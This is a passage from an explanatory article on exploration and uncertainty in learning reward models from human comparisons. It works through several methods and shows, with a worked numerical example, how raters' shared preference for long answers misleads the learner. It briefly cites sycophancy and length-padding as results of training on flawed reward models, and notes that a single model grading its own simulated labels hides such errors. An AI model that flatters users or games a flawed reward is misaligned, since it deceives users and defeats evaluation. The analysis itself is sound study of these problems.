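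An existing optimistic algorithm has at least a 16 percent chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best value for up to ½e^(R/b) rounds, where R is the largest possible reward and b is the weight of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds if R/b is 10, and about 240 million if it is 20.

Comparing every new answer with a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem if the reference is poor, because the new answer then nearly always wins. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard rises as the learner improves. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay for a single prompt with a limited number of answers.

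Another approach looks for uncertainty without favoring high rewards. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and chose the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most about the probability of a win. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Part of the gain came from updating the policy after every batch, which helped even without uncertainty estimates. The thousandfold saving they project at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

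The two principles can be combined when the recorded behavior is fixed but raters can still label it. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects the pairs of recorded robot movements on which its value estimates disagree most for raters to compare. It then learns a policy pessimistically, using a smaller discount factor wherever the estimates vary widely. The method achieved strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

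### When the raters share a mistake

All these methods treat the raters' choices as evidence of the true reward. Suppose a short answer is correct and a long one contains an error. The long answer's true reward is 0.5 lower, so a rater who checked the facts would prefer the long answer 38 percent of the time. But the raters don't check, and they like detail, which adds 1 to the long answer's apparent reward, so they prefer it 62 percent of the time.

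The learner uses the short answer as its reference. The Hoeffding width with δ′ = 0.025 gives an interval for the long answer's chance of winning, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into an interval for the difference in reward:

| Comparisons | Wins for the long answer | Estimated difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.41 | −1.88 or higher |
| 400 | 249 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
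| 40,000 | 24,900 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

With ten comparisons, the interval contains the true difference of −0.5, and the lower-bound learner stays with the correct answer. With 400, the interval lies entirely above zero, so the learner switches to the wrong answer. Another 39,600 comparisons only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An ensemble wouldn't help, because all its members would learn the same preference for length.

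Hahami and colleagues list longer answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the known results of training on a flawed reward model. Such behavior doesn't show where the flaw came from. A wider interval or more data could help if the reward model extrapolated badly from too few comparisons, but neither will help if the raters themselves prefer long or flattering answers.

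The Bradley–Terry formula can also be wrong. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, and two-thirds prefer B to C. From these two comparisons, the formula predicts that 80 percent prefer A to C, but only a third do. Collecting more comparisons of A with B and of B with C would narrow the interval around the wrong prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower bound for raters who differ from one another, and proves that the loss from using it in best-of-N sampling shrinks as 1/√n. But modeling differences between raters still doesn't reveal a mistake they all make.

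Many of the experiments couldn't have revealed such a mistake. Asghari and colleagues simulated their raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and used the same simulator to score the results, so matching any error in its preferences counted as an improvement. In Xu and colleagues' film review task, one language model both labeled the training data and graded the reviews. GSM8K is a stronger test because its questions have known answers.

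When a program can check the answer, developers can replace the reward model with the check itself, which Chen and colleagues list as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For summaries or advice, better raters usually have to provide the correction. If 400 careful raters had checked the facts in the two answers, the long one would have won about 151 comparisons, and the interval would have run from −0.83 to −0.19.
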